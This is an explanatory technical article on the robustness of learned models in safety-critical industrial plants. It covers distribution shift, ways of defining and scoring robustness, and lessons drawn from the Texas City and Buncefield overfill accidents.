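# Robustness of machine learning in critical industrial systems

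## What learned models do in industrial plants

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a general formula until the formula's outputs match recorded examples. The result is a learned model. Ordinary plant software instead follows rules written by a programmer, for instance that a horn sounds when the level in a tank passes 19.7 metres. Refineries, steelworks, power grids, water works and railways use learned models to estimate, forecast, inspect and raise alarms, and in a few places to run the machinery. A model's robustness is, roughly, how little its performance suffers when the data it receives in service differ from the data used to build and test it.

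The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US committee report, calls a system safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include grid control, gas pipelines, water treatment, refinery control and train braking. The committee defines risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, so a plant that rarely fails can still be critical. The term applies to the whole system, whatever software it contains. A model that predicts pump wear is therefore part of a critical system if the pump is on a chemical reactor's cooling circuit, but not if it is at a car wash.

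### From sensor to valve

Filling a fuel tank involves most of the important parts of an industrial control system. A gauge measures the fuel level and sends it as an electrical signal to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and holds the inlet valve open until the two match. The gauge measures the level again as the valve changes it, which makes the system a feedback loop.

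If the loop fails, fuel keeps flowing into the tank. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of regulators and fuel companies, calculated how much time that leaves to stop it. Its example tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 4 centimetres a minute. An automatic trip, which shuts off the flow without operator action, is set at 19.92 metres because it needs two minutes to work. A high-level alarm is set at 19.72 metres, which gives the operator five minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches the trip. The group's second example allows another five minutes for the ordinary shut-off. On this tank, that would put the normal fill level at 19.52 metres, leaving twelve minutes before the fuel reached the rim.

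The alarm and the trip are protection layers, safeguards that can each stop an accident even if the others fail. An alarm layer consists of a sensor, a horn or lamp, an operator and something for the operator to close. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it within the five minutes. The group lets a plant assume a failure rate no lower than one in ten for an ordinary alarm. It also advises against counting the alarm as protection in a simple analysis if it shares a part with another layer or with whatever went wrong.

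Suppose the gauge reads half a metre low. By the time it shows the 19.52 metres at which the controller acts, the real level would be 20.02 metres, over the rim. An alarm wired to the same gauge would stay silent, while one with its own sensor would sound seven minutes before the tank overflowed. In 2009 a tank overflowed at a Puerto Rican fuel terminal where a single float-and-tape gauge was the only defence against overfilling. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2015) concluded that an independent alarm or an automatic shut-off would most likely have prevented the overflow.

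A layer also has to act fast enough. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin *Safeguards need to work, be strong enough & fast enough* (2023) describes a tank farm where staff found the last alarm set at 99% of tank height, too late for an operator to stop the flow. The trip in the British example is set even higher, at 99.6%, but it works because it is automatic and the designers had worked out the timing.

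### Where learned models come in

A learned model can sit almost anywhere along this path. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, places predictive models at every level from field devices and local controllers up to site-wide supervision. Large language models are mostly used above these levels, in the business offices.

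The most established use in the process industries is estimation. Some of the quantities that determine product quality cannot be measured continuously with any affordable instrument, so staff take a sample to the laboratory once a shift or once a day. Between samples, a soft sensor estimates these quantities from temperatures, pressures and flows. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers put one into service. They fit it to past records, check it against records they held back, then run it live alongside the laboratory results. If its values remain reasonable, it becomes the measuring device in a control loop.

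When a controller acts on a model's estimates, a wrong estimate moves a valve. If the model overestimates a concentration, the controller dilutes a product that was already right, and operators may see nothing unusual. The error may not show until the next laboratory sample, 8 or 24 hours later. In mineral processing, such errors can affect safety as well as product quality. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) study thickeners, tanks in which solids settle out of a slurry, where the estimated concentration affects the safety of the waste store downstream. They note that new sampling and retraining can take hours or days, during which the biased estimate continues to affect control and alarms.

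Forecasts usually leave more time to respond. CISA's guidance describes a fictional model meant to give 30 days' warning of a generator failure. The risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early, which wastes money. Missing a failure is worse, because staff then have only the generator's own vibration and temperature alarms to warn them. If a forecast of electricity demand is too low, the grid operator schedules too little generation and has only hours, sometimes less, to find more or disconnect customers.

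Learned models inspect parts on production lines using camera images. Workers notice within a shift if a model rejects good parts, because the scrap bin fills up. But a cracked part that the model passes goes into a machine, and unless a later check catches it, people may discover the mistake only when the part breaks.

Anomaly detectors fit a description of normal readings and flag departures from it, without looking for a particular fault. A missed anomaly does no harm by itself, but people lose the early warning and have only the time that the other layers provide. False alarms do harm more slowly, since they distract operators and can lead to further human error, as CISA points out. They are also hard to avoid. When a steel cold-rolling mill switches to a different product, its readings change even though nothing is wrong, and *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts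 in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) argues that current detectors cannot tell such a healthy change from a real failure.

Other models recommend set points. A person can check the advice before anything moves, but this is a safeguard only if they do check. Bad advice that is accepted can defeat a protection layer without changing it. Suppose a model advises filling the example tank at twice the rate, and the operator agrees. The level now rises 8 centimetres a minute. The trip still works as designed, but it takes two minutes to stop the flow, and the fuel now reaches the rim in one. Some 40 cubic metres spill before the flow stops.

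Direct control is the rarest role for learned models in industrial plants. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Its developers trained it in simulation with reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. Every 180 seconds the controller decides which of two gas engines and a boiler should run, and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. A bad decision can leave the production lines with water that is too cool, or wear out the engines with needless starts. These risks are limited because heat moves slowly and conventional local controllers still work the pumps and valves. The old rule-based program also takes over if the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production. The system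 ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

Lawrence and colleagues found few trials of learned controllers on physical equipment, and many of those used small laboratory tanks or only tuned a conventional controller. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the best met only a fraction of them. CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

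### Training data and service data

Developers normally divide their records into training data, to which the algorithm fits the model, and test data, which they keep back to see how the model does on examples not used in the fitting. Both come from the training distribution, the pattern of which readings occur, how often, and what the correct output is for each. The deployment distribution is the corresponding pattern once the model is in use.

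A good test result carries over to service only if the live data have the same distribution as the test data. *A Novel Method For Designing Transferable Soft Sensors And Its Application* (2020) states that soft sensors generally need this assumption to perform well, and adds that plants behave differently after years of operation. The distributions may also differ from the start, because a well-run plant spends nearly all its time close to its set points and its archives hold few examples of anything else. Engineers then remove some of those examples when they prepare the data. They commonly delete outliers and rows with missing values before fitting a soft sensor, as Lawrence and colleagues report, but the live signal can contain spikes and gaps.

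A learned model still produces an output when its input falls outside the range of its training data, and that output looks like any other. The National Academies committee holds that nobody can trust a model on such inputs, and that it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether the training data covers a new input well. In a drone racing example from its report, a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track.

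### How plant data shift

Any difference between the training and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. Write *x* for the model's inputs and *y* for the correct output. The joint distribution then splits into two factors,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes which outputs go with a given input. Either factor can change.

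Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a plant, the usual cause is a new raw material or operating regime. The physics stays the same, but the model has to work in a region for which it had little or no training data.

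*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compares six elaborate soft sensors with a simple reference sensor, which uses only three inputs, on a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. Over fifty random splits into training and test data, the reference sensor had the largest typical error, 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110 for the others. Near the end of the test period, the unit's operating conditions appeared to change considerably. All the elaborate sensors then drifted away from the measurements, while the reference sensor kept performing well. This evidence comes from one unit and about twenty measurements, so it does not prove that simple models are more robust, but it does show that a ranking on test data can reverse after operating conditions shift. Random splitting hides this risk because it puts data from every period of operation in both the training and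 test sets.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same inputs no longer lead to the same outputs. Suppose a model estimates the flow into the example tank from the pump's speed. As the pump wears, it delivers less fuel at the same speed, and the estimated tank level becomes too high. That error is on the safe side. But if the developers fitted the model to records from the worn pump, and the maintenance crew then installs a new one, more fuel arrives than the model predicts, and the estimated level becomes too low. The inputs look familiar in both cases, so a check for unusual inputs doesn't detect the change.

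Another kind of shift is label shift, in which the mix of correct outputs, p(y), changes but each output still goes with the same kinds of input. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) studies models that estimate semiconductor wafer measurements from production equipment readings. In its factory data, the bulk of the true values moved from lower to higher over several months, and the sensor readings also rose gradually. Real shifts are often mixed like this. Ageing equipment shifts the data gradually, while maintenance or recalibration can shift it overnight.

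Measurement faults are harder to classify under this scheme. The model receives only the readings, so a faulty sensor can change the relation between input and correct output even when the underlying process stays the same. When the tank gauge drifts half a metre low, for example, a reading of 19.5 metres corresponds to a true level of 20. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), however, counts sensor replacement and recalibration as covariate shift because the underlying process has not changed. Zong and colleagues separate measurement faults from changes in the feed or in how quickly the process responds, with one category for a fixed offset and another for a proportional distortion.

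Engineers need to distinguish a change of raw material from a sensor fault because the remedies differ. After a change of raw material, they may need to collect new samples and refit the model. After a sensor fault, they need to fix the sensor. If they retrain on the drifted readings instead, they build the fault into the model, and its estimates will be wrong once the sensor is repaired.

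## How robustness is defined and measured

To say how much a model's performance suffers when its data change, engineers first need a number for performance. The usual choice is the expected loss. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each mistake, such as the squared difference between a tank's estimated and true level. The expected loss of a model *f* is its average cost over all the data that a distribution P would produce:

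L(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the model only answers yes or no, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss L(f, P) equals the probability of a wrong answer. Pai (2025) proves this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* and uses it to connect test results with aircraft safety targets. Nobody knows P exactly, so developers estimate L(f, P) by averaging the loss over their test data.

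Now let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. The model's sensitivity to the move from one to the other is

L(f, Q) − L(f, P),

or, as a relative figure, L(f, Q) / L(f, P). The less the loss grows, the more robust the model. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, use the word in much this way, but they warn that some changes make a task harder for any system. If a refinery switches to a crude oil whose quality varies unpredictably, even the best possible soft sensor will make larger errors, so the increase alone doesn't prove that a model was fragile. They treat robustness as a matter of degree, in which one model is more robust than another.

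A plant's engineers seldom know in advance which Q they will get. What they can do is write down a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model has to cope with, and take the worst expected loss over that set:

L_worst(f) = max L(f, Q) over all Q in 𝒬.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if no change within a specified domain of changes lowers its performance beyond a permitted tolerance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) has nearly the same definition. The tolerance depends on the application, and Ben Braiek and Khomh would allow a much smaller tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

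### Robust to what, and in what respect

A claim of robustness is meaningless unless it specifies the set 𝒬 of distributions it covers. Every model is perfectly robust if 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, and no useful model is robust if 𝒬 contains every possible distribution. For example, suppose a pump-fault detector is wrong on one input in 10,000. The set of all distributions includes one made up entirely of such inputs, on which the detector is always wrong. Even a detector that made no mistakes under P would fail, because the set also includes a distribution with the same readings and the opposite correct answers.

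Realistic sets lie between these extremes, and the choice of set can determine which of two models looks better. One forecaster may cope with a drifting sensor but fail when data go missing, while another does the reverse. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call this the question of "robustness to what", and they consider an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague to be useful. The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For instance, hostile manipulation is a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

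A definition of robustness must also specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable. This choice matters a great deal for alarms. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 readings, 100 of which come from real faults. Before a shift, it misses 2 faults and raises 98 false alarms. After the shift, it misses 60 faults and raises 40 false alarms. It makes 100 mistakes both times, so it appears perfectly robust when measured by accuracy, which stays at 99%, even though it now misses 60% of faults instead of 2%. A loss function that penalized missed faults more than false alarms would have revealed the change.

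### Four other uses of the word

A 2021 technical report on neural networks from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 24029-1, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, this covers every possible distribution, and no model can meet it. Tamponi and colleagues call such definitions too abstract to apply in practice. They also cite the same report for the point that a model may do well across its own field of application and fail entirely outside it, which fits badly with "any circumstances". A 2022 ISO/IEC specification, quoted by Jensen and colleagues, uses the weaker phrase "under a variety of circumstances". A model can satisfy that definition, but the supplier still has to specify the circumstances.

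Software engineers use another definition of robustness. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives both the statistical meaning and an engineering one, the ability to "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", to which it adds the ability to recover after a temporary failure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a similar definition. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, the French railway SNCF, Thales and other companies, the standard requires developers to specify how the program should behave when something abnormal happens, review the design and code for the necessary mechanisms, and test with invalid values, failed inputs and overflowing timers.

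A program can pass all such tests and still be fragile in the statistical sense. Suppose a broken wire makes a tank gauge report a level of minus 3 metres. A robust program rejects the value and warns the operator, without needing the true level. But if the gauge reads half a metre low, the value is still valid, so the program accepts it and functions as specified, while a model that relies on the gauge gives a wrong estimate. Conversely, a model might estimate the level well from other sensors while the wire is broken, and so score well on expected loss, without anyone learning that the gauge has failed.

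Much of the research literature is about small hostile changes, known as adversarial perturbations. Here the attacker may move each input *x* to any point in a region U(x) around it, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes, and the loss counts the worst choice:

L_adv(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in U(x)].

This is again the worst loss over a set of distributions, here the ones someone could produce by moving the inputs of P within their regions. The choice of region therefore matters as much as the choice of 𝒬 did. The same paper acknowledges that users may be unsure which kind of perturbation they want to resist.

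Delseny and colleagues call a network locally robust at a point if it gives the same output for every input within a distance δ of that point, whether or not that output is correct. A model that always answers "no fault" is therefore locally robust everywhere, for any δ. The size of δ also limits what a test can show. If developers show that an estimate hardly changes when each level reading shifts by up to 10 centimetres, they haven't shown how it responds to a gauge that is off by 50 centimetres. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) consider adversarial tests of limited relevance to industry because the perturbations in these tests rarely occur naturally.

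Finally, some people use "robustness" to mean ordinary generalisation, which is how well a model does on new data from the training distribution. In the notation above, this concerns only L(f, P). Ben Braiek and Khomh regard good generalisation as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. By contrast, the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines robustness as consistency between training and test errors, so a model that does very poorly on both can still count as robust. Both definitions are coherent, but the first includes a minimum standard of performance, while the second measures only the change in error. A buyer who expects a model to be robust in the first sense may therefore end up with one that performs consistently badly.

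### Is fragility a fault in the specification?

Pai argues that the usual line between generalisation and robustness is drawn in the wrong place, based on work on an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. In this system, a neural network looks for No Entry signs in camera images so that the crew can be warned. If the network missed signs when the sun was low, a machine learning researcher might say that it generalises well but lacks robustness, whereas Pai would say that the developers defined the operating domain inadequately. Low sun occurs at airports, so the domain should have included images with glare at a realistic frequency. Aviation already regards a lack of robustness in conventional software as a gap in the requirements.

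If developers follow this advice, they no longer need a separate Q for abnormal conditions. They specify one distribution that covers normal, extreme and faulty inputs, and the expected loss under it has two parts:

L = L_r + L_g,

where L_r comes from failures of robustness and L_g is the remainder. The attraction is that a single safety target can then limit both parts, and that developers can reuse the statistics they already have for test error. Pai proposes this split as future work and has not yet worked out how to calculate L_r.

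The braking system's safety analysis, for example, allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images in a row, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If misses in different images were independent, the binomial formula implies that the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and the system would still meet this requirement.

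Bad conditions tend to last, however, and an average over the whole domain can hide this. Suppose 5% of taxi operations take place in low sun, and the network misses the sign in 80% of those images but in only 8% of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.116, or 11.6%, which is within the limit. But low sun affects all 12 images, so the system then fails to confirm the sign about 98% of the time. It would miss the sign in almost 5% of all taxi operations, some 245 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent and says that engineers must verify the finished system without assuming that they are. A specification therefore has to cover both how common abnormal inputs are and how they cluster.

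The argument also assumes that someone can specify the operating domain. Delseny and colleagues think this is possible for simple measurements, such as those from a temperature or speed sensor, whose failures engineers can describe. For a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, they say, it is impossible to define abnormal conditions exactly. They add that people use machine learning partly because they cannot write down the function they want, and would need it less if they could specify every relevant image.

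By this reasoning, Pai's argument is strongest for models that read ordinary plant instruments and weakest for inspection cameras. Even for instruments, the list of possible faults grows quickly when faults are combined. A plant with 50 sensors, each of which can fail in five ways, has 250 single faults but 30,625 pairs of faults on two different sensors. For shifts that nobody foresees, Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest a compromise in which developers compare models on artificial distortions chosen as stand-ins. The comparison is fair, but it can't show that the distortions resemble the shifts that eventually occur in the plant.

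Some omissions from a specification are clearly the developers' fault. Sensors drift in every plant, so a specification that assumes they don't is incomplete. Adding drift to the operating domain gives developers a requirement to test the model against, though it doesn't make the model better at handling drift.

### Turning a change in performance into a score

The simplest robustness formula that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides a model's accuracy on disturbed data by its accuracy on clean data, and averages the result over several disturbances. A score near 1 means that accuracy changed little. Dividing errors instead of accuracies can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, and another's from 80% to 70%. The accuracy ratios are 0.98 and 0.875, so the first model looks more robust. But its error triples from 1% to 3%, while the second model's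 error grows by only half, from 20% to 30%, so the second looks more robust when measured by errors.

Other formulas compare a model with reference models. The mean corruption error, from research on image recognition, divides a model's error on distorted images by that of AlexNet, an older network used as a common reference. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary data, based on the results of many other models. If models with 90% accuracy on ordinary images typically reach 70% on shifted ones, one that reaches 74% has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points. This separates robustness from the benefit of being a better model in general, but it requires a large group of comparable models, which few plants have.

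### Averaging over severity and multiplying

Windmann and colleagues designed their 2025 measure for models that forecast sensor readings in industrial systems. The model receives a window of past readings and predicts the next ones. The researchers disturb the window in ten ways and measure how much worse the forecast becomes. Some disturbances alter the values, for instance by adding a constant offset, random noise or a single spike. Others freeze a sensor's reading, remove a stretch of data, or speed up or slow down the sampling. Two affect only discrete signals, such as whether a valve is open or closed.

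Each disturbance has a severity *s* that runs from 0, for no disturbance, to 1, for the strongest one that the researchers consider realistic. In the case of noise, they add *s* times a standard normal random number to each affected reading. For every window they calculate the relative performance

r(s) = (clean error + ε) / (disturbed error + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that the disturbance did no harm, and 0.5 means that it doubled the error. Averaging r(s) over all severities and all test windows gives a score for that disturbance, R_d. The overall score is the product

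R = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_10.

Suppose that under drift a model's error rises linearly from 0.20 at severity 0 to 0.60 at severity 1. Ignoring ε, its relative performance at severity *s* is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40s), or 1 / (1 + 2s). The average over severities from 0 to 1 is (ln 3) / 2, or about 0.55. Relative performance at full severity is only 0.33, but the milder levels raise the average.

Windmann and colleagues multiply the ten scores so that good results under some disturbances can't offset a complete failure under another. If a model scores 0 on one disturbance and 1 on the other nine, the average is 0.90 but the product is 0. They also considered using the lowest score, but decided against it because it might not reflect gradual losses under the other disturbances.

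Multiplying the scores makes the overall score depend on how many disturbances the researchers list. A model that scores 0.95 on each of ten disturbances has an overall score of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The same model would score 0.77 if the researchers had listed five disturbances and 0.36 if they had listed twenty. Splitting drift into upward and downward drift would lower the score without any change in the model. In a plant with no discrete signals, the two disturbances for such signals don't apply, so the model would score 0.66 on the remaining eight.

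The product can also be the same for a model that loses a little everywhere and one that loses a lot in one place. Ten scores of 0.95 give about 0.60, and so do nine perfect scores and a single 0.60. The difference matters to a plant, especially if the 0.60 is for the fault its sensors have most often. Taking the tenth root of the product would remove the dependence on the length of the list. Ten scores of 0.95 would then give 0.95, and a complete failure would still give 0. Without such a correction, a score of 0.60 can only be compared with scores from the same list.

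### Taking the worst degradation ratio

A year later, some of the same researchers built a measure that avoids the product. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, which tests forecasting models on eight simulated sensor faults. Four change the recorded values: a constant offset, a shrunken signal, added noise and a single spike. Two distort the timing. In the seventh, some sensors stick at an old value, and in the eighth, all sensors lose data at once.

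Only the inputs change. The forecast still has to match what really happened next, and the researchers use the same test windows with and without the fault, so any increase in error comes from the fault itself. They draw severities evenly between 0 and 1. For most of the faults a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of those eligible. They then average the errors and divide:

degradation ratio = mean fault-time error / mean clean error.

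A ratio of 1 means the fault made no difference on average, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the error. Each model gets eight ratios, and its robustness score is the largest of them. The benchmark also reports the clean error and the error under the fault that produced the largest ratio.

Adding a fault to the list raises the worst ratio only if the new fault is more damaging than all the others. If every fault had a ratio of 1.05, the worst ratio would be 1.05 whether the list had five faults or twenty. This measure is close to the worst loss over a stated set, with the eight faults as the set, except that the benchmark averages across severities within each fault before taking the worst case across faults.

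The two measures also average in a different order, which can change the result considerably. For example, a model might have clean errors of 0.01 and 0.39 on two test windows, and fault-time errors of 0.10 and 0.40. The 2025 measure first divides each clean error by the matching fault-time error, which gives relative performances of 0.10 and 0.975. Their average is 0.54, which suggests that the error has nearly doubled. SensorFault-Bench first averages the clean errors to 0.20 and the fault-time errors to 0.25, then divides the second by the first to get 1.25. The 2025 figure is so low because the model forecast one window almost perfectly, so a small absolute increase in error counted as a tenfold loss.

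A sudden collapse has the opposite effect. Suppose one model's error climbs steadily with severity from 0.20 to 1.00, while another's stays at 0.20 until severity 0.9 and then jumps to 4.20. Both have a mean fault-time error of 0.60 and a degradation ratio of 3, so SensorFault-Bench would score them equally on this fault. On the 2025 measure, the steady model gets 0.40 and the model that collapses gets about 0.90, because relative performance can't fall below 0 and a huge error therefore lowers the score hardly more than a large one. If the main concern is a catastrophic loss, the ranking should be reversed. Jensen and colleagues warn of such performance "cliffs" in modern learned systems. Neither average reveals the cliff, but a plot of error against severity would.

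### Why a ratio needs the errors beside it

A low degradation ratio can simply mean that a model was poor to begin with. Suppose Model A has a clean error of 0.20 and a fault-time error of 0.60, so its ratio is 3. Model B has a clean error of 0.40 and the same fault-time error of 0.60, so its ratio is 1.5. By the ratio alone, Model B is twice as robust. But it is no better than Model A during the fault, and worse at all other times. If the fault is present for a fraction *q* of the time, the average errors are

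Model A: 0.20 + 0.40q
Model B: 0.40 + 0.20q.

These are equal only if *q* is 1, when the sensor never works properly. At any other value Model A is better, so an engineer who relied on the ratio would choose the wrong model.

The same thing happens with real data. Windmann and colleagues tested forecasters on motorway traffic readings. A simple forecaster that repeats the previous day's pattern had a worst ratio of 1.21, against 1.68 for a neural network called PatchTST. But the simple forecaster's error during faults was about twice as large, at 1.54 against 0.76.

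The ratio also depends on how easy the task is. In one of their tests, the simple forecaster predicted the oil temperature of an electricity transformer. Shortening the forecast from 96 hours to 6 raised its worst ratio from 1.97 to 7.50. Its error during the fault fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but its error on clean data fell by a much larger proportion. Someone who compared only the ratios would conclude that short forecasts are more dangerous to rely on when a sensor fails, although they were more accurate.

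Suppose Model C has a clean error of 0.30 and a fault-time error of 0.45. Its ratio is 1.5, the same as Model B's, but its error during the fault is lower than Model A's. Its average error is lower than Model A's only if the fault is present more than 40% of the time, which would be very unusual in a well-run plant. But if the plant becomes unsafe whenever the error exceeds 0.50, only Model C is acceptable, however rare the fault is. Choosing between Models A and C therefore requires the fault-time error and the error limit set by the plant's safety analysis, not just the ratio.

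To set such a limit, engineers have to convert the errors back into physical units. SensorFault-Bench measures every signal in standard deviations and reports mean squared errors. If a tank's level has a standard deviation of 2 metres, an error of 0.20 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.9 metres, and an error of 0.60 to about 1.5 metres. A degradation ratio of 3 therefore means the typical miss has grown by a factor of 1.7. Either miss would be far too large for the fuel tank whose alarm sits 28 centimetres below the rim.

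Engineers also need to compare models under the same fault. The benchmark takes each model's fault-time error from that model's own worst case, which could be noise for one and a stuck sensor for another. If a plant's sensors mostly drift, engineers can use the benchmark's separate figures for each fault to compare the models' errors under drift.

The fault severities are still artificial. Windmann and colleagues used the same settings across very different datasets to make them comparable, but did not estimate how often each fault occurs or how severe it usually is in operation. They test one fault at a time and leave out feedback loops. They state that the scores cannot certify safety or determine operating limits, and that plant operators have to check their chosen model against recordings of their own plant's faults.

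## What accident investigations show about catastrophic loss

A wrong level reading leads to an accident when it keeps a valve open and the safeguards behind that valve also fail. Two large accidents in 2005, at an oil refinery in Texas and a fuel depot in England, happened this way, and investigators reconstructed both in detail. Neither involved a learned model, so they show how a wrong signal can lead to disaster, but not how often learned models would produce such signals.

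### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. The tower separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts, and the startup procedure called for about 2 metres of liquid at the bottom. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the night shift pumped in more than that, until the level transmitter, which sends the reading to the control room, showed 99%. Operators commonly did this because the level tended to drop during a startup and they did not want to lose the flow to a furnace. The true depth was already 4 metres, but the transmitter could not measure above 2.7 metres.

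The next morning, the day operator closed the outlet valve at the bottom of the tower after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost none flowed out, while the reading kept falling.

| Time | Reading | Level shown | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
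| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter calculated the level from the buoyant force on a body suspended in the liquid. Once the body was fully submerged, adding liquid didn't change the reading, which then depended only on the liquid's density. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell. The CSB calculated from tests after the accident that the submerged instrument would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The liquid at the base of the tower reached about 149 °C, where its relative density was about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, which was the reading ten minutes before the tower overflowed.

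The transmitter worked, but its calibration did not suit the hot liquid. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different fluid. This was concept shift in a conventional instrument, because the same reading now corresponded to a different liquid level. A check for unusual values would have passed every reading in the table.

The falling reading also matched what the operator expected, because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. A second high-level alarm, with its own switch, should have sounded at 2.4 metres, but worn and misaligned parts had probably jammed it. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had gone down. The first alarm, which used the transmitter's reading, had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators expected that during a startup and learned nothing new from it.

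Other checks failed too. A sight glass on the tower could have shown that the liquid was above the transmitter's range, but residue had made it unreadable for years. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was. Even with that error, comparing the flows would have exposed the problem, because feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day and about four-fifths of it appeared to be staying in the unit. But the control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. The tower also had no automatic trip.

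When the pressure rose, the operators grew concerned about the lack of flow out of the tower and reopened the outlet valve. This was the right correction, but it came too late and briefly made things worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which made the tower's contents expand faster. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led to the relief valves. The valves opened, as they should under high pressure, and discharged about 196,500 litres into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum's alarm didn't sound, probably because its float had a hole. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

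Technicians had tested the drum's alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a rod. This confirmed that the switch worked, but not that the float would rise with the liquid. In a similar failure, an earlier safety review had cited the tower's level transmitter and alarm as reasons to consider an overfill not credible, but nobody then added them to the list of critical instruments.

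The CSB blamed management as well as the instruments. Operations staff had reported the faulty transmitter and dirty sight glass before the startup, but supervisors had put off the repairs. A supervisor also stopped technicians from checking the remaining alarms because there was no time. The investigators traced these decisions to years of cost-cutting and weak safety management. A better level estimate might have prevented this accident, but the same managers could have neglected the system producing that estimate too.

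### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

The second accident happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire. *Buncefield* (2011), by the Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in England and Wales, gives the sequence of events. At 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, and the reading in the control room stopped rising. The tank's three high-level alarms all used that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch, set higher, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it also failed. Petrol started to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and the vapour exploded at 6:01.

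The three alarms gave the supervisors three chances to notice a rising level but did not protect against a stuck gauge. Supervisors normally waited for an alarm before they acted on a filling tank. The gauge display for Tank 912 was also at or near the back of a stack of tank displays on a single screen. Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. An increase of that size cuts the time left to fill a tank by almost 40%.

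The separate switch had a test lever that disabled it when left in the lower position. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, which kept the switch working, but the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they left it off. A routine test could therefore succeed and leave the switch disabled. The lower position served no purpose on this tank, and after the accident the manufacturer added a pin to stop the lever from dropping that far.

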